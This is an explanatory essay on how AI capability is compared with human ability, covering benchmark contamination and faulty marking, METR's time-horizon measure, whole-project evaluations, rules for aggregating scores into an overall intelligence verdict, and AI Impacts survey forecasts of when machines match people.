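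The published results don't rule out that Astra had practised on similar games. But its notes during play are some evidence against simple recall, because a player who already knew the solution would hardly need to work out the rules. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a shorthand for each game, recording where things were, what moved them and which steps to take next.

A hidden test also becomes less reliable as more people use it. Entrants in the ARC competitions ran about 10,000 evaluations over four years. Even if they saw only their scores, they could keep any change that raised the score, including those that raised it by luck.

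The competition results also show how much the many-machines reading can differ from the single-system reading. In 2020 the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles, but 49% were solved by at least one entry. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* notes that the top three entries of 2024 averaged 44.5%, so they may have solved only puzzles that some program had already solved four years earlier. Combining those abilities in one program was still progress, but a reader who saw only the winning scores might think machines had learned to solve many new puzzles.

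### Faulty marking and saturated tests

Benchmarks can contain mistakes too. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real software problems, and automatic tests check the fixes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these problems had faulty tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

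The faulty tests lowered models' scores and the leaked problems raised them, but these errors don't simply cancel out. If a test accepts only one particular version of a correct repair, a model that has memorized that version has a large advantage over one that solves the problem itself. A very high score on such a benchmark may therefore be a reason to suspect memorization.

FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, also needed corrections. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest part, was about 5% in July 2025. In June 2026 Epoch issued a new version that corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on this version of Tier 4, which would mean solving all but one of the 43 problems.

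Tier 4 is now *saturated*, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them or measure further improvement. We also can't conclude from a score of 98% that a system beats humans unless we know how humans would do under the same conditions. Probably very few mathematicians could solve most of these problems outside their own speciality, so Astra may well be ahead of nearly all of them individually. But the score doesn't show whether it is ahead of specialists on problems in their own field.

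### Reliability and METR's time horizon

A machine that succeeds once may fail the next time, and most scores don't show how often this happens. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of finding the right numbers in real spreadsheets and reports, is an exception. IBTimes UK reports that Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts. Its average score on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the other questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. A client who could not check the answers would do better to look at the share of questions answered correctly every time than at the average.

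METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes the success rate in its best-known measure, the *time horizon*. It gives models many tasks that people have also done and measures each task's difficulty by how long people took. It then fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours or can reliably do any task that takes a person two hours.

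The 80% horizon is usually much shorter. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. This is partly because longer tasks offer more opportunities to go wrong. If GPT-5 had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task and completed half of the tasks that take people 137 minutes, it would complete 80% of those that take people about 44 minutes. The actual figure was lower, presumably because some short tasks are also hard for a model.

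METR's curve takes this into account. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the time a task takes a person, the chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures give β ≈ 0.8, a gentle slope, so the tasks must become more than five times shorter before the success rate rises from 50% to 80%. At 99%, the same curve would give a horizon of about half a minute. That is only a rough extrapolation, but it shows how little a 50% horizon tells anyone who needs near-certainty.

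The choice of success rate can change which model is ahead. At 50%, xAI's Grok 4 had a longer horizon than OpenAI's o3, at 1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes. But at 80%, o3 was one of the two leading models before GPT-5, with a horizon of 20 minutes, so Grok 4 must have been behind it. Neither rate is right for every use. A 50% success rate may be good enough if someone can quickly spot and discard the failures, as a programmer often can by running the program, but it would be useless for a contract that nobody will reread.

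Newer models have much longer horizons than these. By May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because its set had too few tasks of that length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers tasks that bear on AI research, and its full title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

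### Does winning at the tasks mean winning at the job?

Suppose that a job has 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A machine succeeds 99.9% of the time on 19 of them and 50% of the time on the last. A human succeeds 98% of the time on every step. If failures on different steps are independent, their chances of finishing the job are

- Machine: 0.999¹⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 49%
- Human: 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

The machine is better than the human at 19 of the 20 tasks but worse at the job as a whole, so anyone who only counted tasks would wrongly conclude that it is better at the job.

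Improving the machine's strong steps would hardly help, because even if it became perfect at all 19, it would still finish only 50% of jobs. But if it improved from 50% to 68% on the weak step, it would match the human. Forecasts based on the number of tasks machines can do may therefore overestimate or underestimate their progress at the whole job. Machines can master many tasks with little effect on the job, and then overtake people quite suddenly when they improve at the last weak one.

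An employer would probably use both. If the machine does the 19 steps and the human does the last, together they finish 96% of jobs, much more than either finishes alone. The human's job would change a great deal, even though the machine would not be better at the whole of it.

The example also assumes that nobody notices a failure in time to fix it. If the machine can detect that the last step has failed and gets one more try, its chance on that step rises to 75%, and it finishes 74% of jobs, more than the human's 67%. (A human who could redo every failed step once would finish 99%.) Tasks with a quick and reliable check are easier for machines because developers can train models on them by rewarding correct answers, and the models can try again when they fail. Training and retrying are both harder when success is a matter of judgement.

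### Results on whole projects

Doing well on the parts of a job doesn't show that a machine can do the whole job, so some researchers have tested machines on whole pieces of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents (models that can use software and work through many steps on their own) on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. The agents received the client's instructions and files. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

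That result dates from October 2025, before any of today's leading models, so it is a poor guide to what current agents can do. But it was striking even then, because the same generation of models was already doing very well on many tests of separate skills. The human standard was also demanding because, as with ARC-AGI-3, the machines had to match people who had succeeded. The researchers compared the agents' work with finished professional work, leaving out projects that freelancers had abandoned or botched.

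Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a harder task. The agents received the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and those researchers graded the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The graders also knew the subject much better than an overworked anonymous reviewer would.

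The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. But they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. This looks much like the 20-step job, because the agents succeeded at everything except deciding what was worth finding out.

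Two papers are a very small sample, and their authors may have undervalued approaches that differed from their own. Kirgis and colleagues also chose high-quality papers, whose authors had probably spent far longer than six days on them. Many human researchers given the same question and six days would have failed too. The study shows that these agents could not replace the people who wrote the papers, but it does not show that the agents were worse than an average researcher.

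More recent tests point the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test is hard for people too, so the first result is less informative about who is better than the second, for which Newsroom America reports a human comparison.

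In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology commentator Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks are systematically misleading because they favour tidy tasks, which a computer can mark, whereas real work is messy even in computing. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and concludes that the models can handle only much shorter tasks at work than METR's chart suggests. He says the length of task that AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart had predicted.

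The objection to tidy tasks is strong, and METR has been adding messier tasks partly to meet it. But the companies' data have their own selection problem. Employees choose which tasks to give a model, and they are likely to give it harder ones as it improves, so its success rate could stay level or even fall while the model gets better.

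## Going from many tasks to intelligence overall

A machine might be far ahead of a group of humans on some tasks and well behind on others. Sound results for every task that matters, with fair conditions, no leaked questions and a known group of humans, may therefore still not show whether the machine is more intelligent than those humans. Judging overall intelligence also requires an *aggregation rule*, a method for combining scores on many tasks into one result. Two people can agree about every score and still disagree about the verdict because they use different rules.

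### An example with five domains

Imagine a machine that takes tests in five domains, on scales that put a human expert at 100. It scores 1,000 in calculation, 130 in coding, 110 in writing, 60 in long-term learning and 20 in physical manipulation. Five common rules give these results:

| Rule | Method | Machine's result | Ahead of the expert's 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by five | 264 | Yes |
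| Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the fifth root | 111 | Yes |
| Capped mean | Count any score above 100 as 100, then take the arithmetic mean | 76 | No |
| Harmonic mean | Divide five by the sum of 1/score | 59 | No |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 20 | No |

The rules differ in how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. The arithmetic mean sets no limit. The machine falls short of the expert by 40 points in learning and 80 in manipulation, but its surplus of 900 in calculation is several times the combined shortfall. With the minimum, strength in other domains doesn't help, because only the lowest score counts.

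The geometric mean depends on ratios, so ten times human level in one domain exactly offsets a tenth of human level in another. With the harmonic mean, low scores matter much more. Doubling the machine's score in manipulation would raise its result from 59 to 84, while making it ten times better at calculation would add less than one point. The capped mean gives no credit for being superhuman in any domain, so a machine can score at most 100, and only if it at least matches the expert in every domain.

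Another defect of the arithmetic mean is that, when the scores are ratios, who comes out ahead can depend on whether we set the human or the machine at 100. With the human at 100 in each domain, the machine's mean score is 2.6 times the human's. With the machine at 100, the human scores 10, 77, 91, 167 and 500, and the mean of 169 is 1.7 times the machine's. The geometric mean puts the machine 11% ahead either way.

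The list of domains matters as much as the rule. Removing physical manipulation raises the harmonic mean from 59 to 116, which moves the machine from well behind the expert to ahead. It also matters whether the claim is about one machine or many. Suppose we add a robot that scores 120 in manipulation and almost nothing in anything else. Taking the better score in each domain raises the minimum from 20 to 60, although neither machine has improved.

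Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats four of the five rules as cases of one formula, the generalised mean. For *n* scores s₁ to sₙ it is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The number *p* controls how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. Setting it to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is the limit as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum is the limit as *p* becomes more and more negative. The invented machine is ahead of the expert when *p* is above about −0.14 and behind below it. It would be hard to argue that the right value is −0.1 rather than −0.2.

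Majumdar describes a different kind of rule, which scores a machine by the level it reaches on all but a small share of tasks. If the five domains come up equally often, the machine's level is 60 when we ignore its worst fifth of tasks and 110 when we ignore its worst two fifths. This rule is probably the closest match to claims about "virtually all" tasks, and the example shows how much such a claim depends on the number of exceptions.

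One way to choose a rule is to consider how the verdict will be used. If tasks arrive one at a time and an employer can give each one to whoever does it best, the machine's clumsiness matters very little, so a rule that allows compensation is reasonable. If every job needs all five abilities, a stricter rule makes more sense, because the weakest ability may determine whether the job gets done, as in the earlier example of the 20-step job.

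### The Legg-Hutter measure

If leaving out one domain can reverse a verdict, whoever chooses the domains has a lot of influence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) avoids this by including every task that a computer could set. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is anything that responds to them with observations and a reward, such as a game that awards points for winning. The agent can be a program or a person pressing keys, so in principle machines and humans can be measured on the same scale.

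The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

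The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count more. Some such weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they consider it part of intelligence to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

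Legg and Hutter's measure is a weighted sum, so success in one environment can make up for failure in another, but no environment can contribute more than its own weight. Deep Blue scores badly because it can only play chess, which has very little weight. If the shortest description of chess is 100 bits longer than that of a trivial guessing game, the guessing game counts about 10³⁰ times as much. Legg and Hutter conclude that a very basic learning program, which merely keeps a table of which actions have worked, is more intelligent than Deep Blue because it can make some progress in almost any environment.

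This is a sensible result if the aim is to measure breadth. But running a hospital would also take a very long program to describe, so it too would have almost no weight. A high score would be some evidence that an agent could learn to run one, since it must be good at learning in general, but the measure hardly tests that ability directly. Genewein and colleagues, who use the measure as the theoretical background for their definition of superintelligence, suggest that one could restrict it to tasks of present and future human interest, but somebody would then have to draw up a list of tasks again.

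The bigger difficulty is that nobody can calculate the score. To know that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output, we would have to know that no shorter program produces it. Some of the shorter programs may run forever, and no general method can tell us which. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to this problem, known as the halting problem. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment before each action, gets the highest possible score, but nobody can compute AIXI either.

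Researchers have looked for substitutes. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* considers giving more weight to environments that a computer can run quickly, instead of those with short descriptions. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly and proposes an approximation. Any approximation requires choosing a programming language in which to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter expect reasonable choices to make only a small difference to the length of a program, but a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000. The measure gives "more intelligent overall" a precise meaning, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular machine has passed a particular person.

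### Ten domains of human ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from human abilities instead of all possible tasks. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on mental tests. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

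The researchers leave out physical skills. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard list of the theory's broad abilities has 16 entries, and they drop six physical or sensory ones. Physical manipulation, the invented machine's worst domain, would therefore not count. The ten remaining domains can each contribute up to 10 percentage points to the total:

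| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's scores are very uneven. It got full marks in mathematics, which included calculus questions, but zero in storing new memories, which included recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Many of the tasks it failed are easy for people.

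Both totals date from October 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. At the time, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year.

The total is a mean of capped scores. GPT-5 gets one point for reading speed, and it could not get more no matter how much faster than a person it read. So the score can show how close a machine is to AGI, but not how far it exceeds human level in anything. A machine reaches 100% only with full marks in all ten domains, which is why, as Aguilera Briones explains, a jagged system can't pass.

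Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the tests, not just someone with a degree. The 57% score therefore doesn't mean 57% of a typical graduate's intelligence. Many graduates might score below 100% too, so a machine could be better than most of them before it counted as AGI.

The weights are also a choice, as the researchers acknowledge. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If long-term memory storage were the only domain that counted for 20%, GPT-5 would score 51%.

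Fourati thinks the arithmetic mean of scores like these is too high. He argues that human abilities depend on one another, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term memory, so a severe weakness in one should keep the overall score low. His measure averages M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score to 24% and GPT-4's to 7%.

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. The result depends on the number chosen. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, but it would be about 25% if that number were 100 times larger. Strict rules can also make the overall score jump suddenly. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 3 points out of 10, its ordinary total would rise only from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 54%.

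Fourati points out that his 24% is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle test from ARC Prize. This is weak support, because percentages on two different scales have no reason to match. He makes a better point about the domain scores, which are themselves averages. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning combines full marks for deduction with none for adapting to unstated rules. Combining the narrow abilities with a geometric mean, weighted in the same way, lowers the reasoning score to about 2 out of 10.

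Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They say an AI with a total score of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

The researchers also warn about "capability contortions", in which developers use a model's strengths to cover its weaknesses. For example, a model that can't store new memories may reread a long record of earlier work each time, much as GPT-6 Astra relied on notes and memory features in ARC-AGI-3. If a claim is only about results, a workaround that succeeds is as good as the real ability. But they expect this workaround to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience, as many ordinary jobs do.

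### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Other researchers combine existing benchmark results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, turns scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. A simple average wouldn't work, because few models have scores on all the same benchmarks and the older benchmarks are saturated.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which adapts a technique examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Suppose models A and B took an easy test, and B and C took a hard one. B's two results give an idea of how much harder the second test is, so we can compare A with C. With many models and tests, a computer can find the model capabilities and test difficulties that best fit all the results.

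The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If D is 150 and *a* is 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 scores 12% and one with 170 scores 88%. If *a* is 0.3, the same two models score below 1% and above 99%, so a steep benchmark goes from nearly impossible to saturated over a short range of capability.

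Like a mean, the index lets strong results on some benchmarks offset weak results on others, so a model with steady results and one with very uneven results can have the same capability score. The index also measures only what its benchmarks cover. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study that uses the index, lists them in five groups: coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and tasks for agents.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. *Frontier Lag* explains that Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If Epoch added 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty, the formula would predict the same scores, since only the difference C − D matters. So the 15% increase from 130 to 150 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more intelligent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates a single capability for each model in a similar way, also describes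 its scale as arbitrary. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

The order of the models seems more reliable than the numbers. *Messier* (2026) applied a simpler version of the method to a separate collection of agent tasks and compared the resulting ranking with Epoch's. Across 74 models the rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was about the same for programming and mathematics taken separately. So the ranking doesn't depend heavily on Epoch's choice of benchmarks.

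### What a general factor shows

An index like this works reasonably well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. People's test scores show the same pattern, which psychologists call the *positive manifold*. Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining many correlated scores with a few underlying variables. The variable common to all the tests is the *general factor*, or *g*, which is the "general intelligence" at the top of the hierarchy in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

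There is evidence of something similar in AI models, but its meaning is uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that models' abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing used to train them. The common factor among models may therefore be largely a measure of scale. Developers give newer models more computing and try to improve them at many things at once, so scores on unrelated tests would rise together even if the models had no single underlying ability. Ilić and Gignac ask in their paper's title whether the pattern indicates general intelligence or only achievement.

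Even a perfect general factor would not say whether machines had passed humans. Suppose three models and a person take two tests:

| | Mathematics | Long-term memory |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 2 |
| Model B | 60 | 3 |
| Model C | 80 | 4 |
| Person | 50 | 90 |

The two tests correlate perfectly among the models, so one number is enough to rank them. But we can't use that number to rank the person against them, because the person is between A and B in mathematics and far above all three models in memory. A factor describes differences within the group that took the tests. Human IQ scores are also relative to a group, since a score of 100 is the average for a population of people.

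Factor analysis can miss a weakness that all models share. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores can't correlate with anything, so the test wouldn't contribute to a general factor, however important memory is to people.

Using the same benchmarks to place people and models on one scale assumes that whatever is hard for models is also hard for people, which is often false. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, untrained members of the public could finish games that no model could finish, while the same models could solve mathematics problems that most of those people couldn't. We would have to use more than one scale or settle for an average position that described neither result well.

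### Is general intelligence one thing?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for the right rule, because intelligence is not a single quantity or is not what these tests measure. François Chollet, who created the original ARC test, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what a system knew at the start and how much it practiced. If two players reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten hours and the other after ten thousand, the faster learner is more intelligent under this definition.

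Legg and Hutter agree that dealing with a hard problem immediately can be a matter of experience rather than intelligence. They give the example of a young child, who learns very quickly but can't yet do many things an adult can.

On this view, most of the scores in the five-domain example measure the wrong thing. The machine's score of 1,000 in calculation may reflect what engineers built into it, so we would need to know how quickly it could learn something new. This is a good reason to test learning directly, as ARC-AGI-3 does. But we would still need an aggregation rule, because a machine might learn games quickly and languages slowly.

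In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker describes the mind as a system of specialised modules that natural selection shaped for different problems, such as recognising objects or understanding other people. If he is right, human intelligence may be a collection of separate faculties, with no general-purpose one for a machine to exceed.

However, having separate parts doesn't rule out a useful overall measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues compare general intelligence to an engine's horsepower. An engine has many parts that do different jobs, but its power is still a real property of the whole.

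In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further and deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that people are good at the tasks that mattered for survival and mistake this for generality because they can't see their own blind spots. For example, we consider Magnus Carlsen brilliant at chess only because we compare him with other people, but he is poor compared with a modern chess program, which is no longer especially hard to write. Humans also can't echolocate, though some animals can.

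According to the paper, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time and memory, and that under real limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

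Goldfeder and colleagues seem right that humans are not general in an absolute sense. But as with Majumdar's similar objection, this doesn't affect the claim that machines will surpass humans, who can be surpassed even if their range of abilities is narrow.

They also reject the Legg-Hutter definition because no system with finite resources could do well across every computable environment. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single method works best on every problem. This is a serious objection to making universal ability a goal for engineers, but a less serious one to the measure, since one agent can score higher than another without coming near the maximum. Legg and Hutter also give some environments more weight than others, whereas the theorem's conclusion depends on treating all problems alike.

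Instead of AGI, they propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do tasks that humans can't. They would measure it mainly by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. An advantage of this measure is that it tests learning, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

### Comparing without a single scale

The correlation between human abilities is good evidence that "general intelligence" refers to something. Knowing how well someone scores on a reasoning test helps us predict their scores on memory and vocabulary tests, so a single number is a useful, though incomplete, summary of a person's abilities.

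We can't assume that a machine's abilities are correlated the way a person's are. A person who could do calculus but not remember yesterday's conversation would be very unusual and probably ill, but GPT-5 had this profile. Tests designed for people often cover a few abilities and rely on the correlation to estimate the rest, so testers have to check a machine's other abilities separately.

Comparing overall ability doesn't always require a single scale, though. A healthy adult is more capable than a toddler, however many points of arithmetic are worth one point of vocabulary, because the adult is better at nearly everything. Similarly, if the invented machine improved to 105 in long-term learning and 101 in physical manipulation, it would be ahead of the expert in all five domains. All the uncapped rules in the table would put it above 100, and the capped mean would give it the highest possible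 score. The choice of rule would then no longer affect the verdict, although critics could still object to the choice of domains.

Disputes about the rule are therefore mostly about jagged machines. If a machine is worse than people only at something like identifying perfumes, hardly anyone will care how much weight that task deserves. A weakness in long-term learning is much harder to dismiss as a minor exception, because someone who can't learn from last week's work will struggle in almost any job.

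## Reading forecasts that use different definitions

A forecasting question usually contains its own aggregation rule. "Every task" applies the minimum rule, because the answer is no if people are still better at even one task. Small differences in wording can therefore move a forecast date by decades. In 2023, AI researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but put the 50% date for every occupation at 2116.

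To interpret either date, a reader needs to know the wording of the question, who answered it, what they had to assume, and the method for combining hundreds of answers into one year.

### Every task and every occupation

Both dates come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016, it has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It asks some of them about tasks and others about occupations.

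The tasks group estimates when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI). The occupations group estimates when unaided machines will be able to do the same for every occupation (FAOL). Both groups are told to think about feasibility, not adoption.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest round, which took place in December 2024, although the results didn't appear until September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports its dates, and Grace and colleagues give those for the earlier rounds:

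| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Some accounts give 2059 for HLMI in 2022. Small later changes to the code and data moved it to 2060.)

In every round, the researchers' answers put HLMI more than half a century before FAOL, which is strange. An occupation is a collection of tasks, or one large task, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. In the earlier example of the 20-step job, the machine lost to the human because of one weak step, and HLMI leaves no weak steps. HLMI allows a different machine for each task, but FAOL does too, so this doesn't explain the order. HLMI should therefore arrive at about the same time as FAOL or later.

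Each respondent got only one of the two questions, chosen at random, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce this result. The random assignment also makes it unlikely that the gap comes from differences between the two groups.

### Possible explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that the cause is still unclear in the 2024 round. Of the explanations Grace and colleagues suggest, the simplest is a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently depending on its wording. "Occupation" may make people think of something harder to replace than "task" does.

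But the two questions also differed in what came before them. Before the FAOL question, respondents were asked when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They were then asked to name an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could replace, and to estimate when that would happen. The HLMI group wasn't asked these questions first.

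Thinking about the hardest case first is a sensible way to answer a question about "all" tasks or jobs, so the FAOL group may have answered more carefully. One result from 2023 suggests that the HLMI group was not thinking about the hardest tasks. Researchers put the 50% date for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, but the 50% date for HLMI, which is supposed to cover every task, only 24 years away. These answers are odd but not strictly contradictory, because a machine could be better than human mathematicians without having solved a problem that has defeated them too.

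Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The 2023 data give some evidence against this as the main explanation. Researchers expected machines to be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years, before HLMI and long before FAOL. When they named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77. Manual jobs could be spread over several smaller categories, so these counts don't show that few people thought of them, but physical work was evidently not the only obstacle respondents had in mind.

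Another possibility is that some of the FAOL group gave a date for when machines would actually replace people, despite being told to consider feasibility. Grace and colleagues consider this possible because of what they saw when testing the questions. The mistake would be easy to make, since people who imagine an occupation ending are likely to imagine its workers leaving. The published answers can't show how many respondents made it.

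Only the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could allow for wars and other disasters, which would make its dates later. This probably explains only a small part of the gap. In 2023, the HLMI group gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so its figure for 2037 was probably around 30%. The FAOL group gave a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037. If both groups had the same event in mind and the condition accounted for the whole difference, the FAOL group would have had to see about a two-thirds chance that disaster would prevent it by 2037, and few of them can have been that pessimistic.

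The random assignment rules out a difference between the groups, and based on the figures, physical work and disruption look like weak explanations on their own. The data can't separate the effects of the word "occupation", the warm-up questions and confusion about adoption, because all three occurred together. A future survey could separate them by giving a random half of the HLMI group the same warm-up and adding the condition about science to half of the FAOL questions.

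Grace and colleagues also made an estimate from past progress. They asked researchers how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they started working in it, and assumed the same pace in future. For example, an area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another 20. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. However, each researcher reported on only one area, and machines can't do "every task" until the slowest area reaches human level.

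My reading would be unimportant if one of the dates were clearly right, but neither is.

The HLMI date is probably too early for a question about literally every task, and the FAOL date is probably too late for a question about feasibility alone.

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The dates in the surveys also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the chance that the milestone would arrive within each.

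In 2023, people who had to supply the years put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years, by 2040, while those who had to supply the probabilities put it at 34 years, or 2057. Both groups were forecasting the same event and people were assigned to them at random, so the form of the question must have caused most of the difference. Perhaps a list that ends at 50 years makes 50 years seem a normal wait.

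Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between two groups who answered quite differently, and whether the true figure is 2045 or 2050 matters little.

Comparisons between rounds are safer, because each round used both versions. Researchers came to expect HLMI sooner between 2022 and 2023, since even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years that the combined answers gave in 2022.

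### Turning many answers into one date

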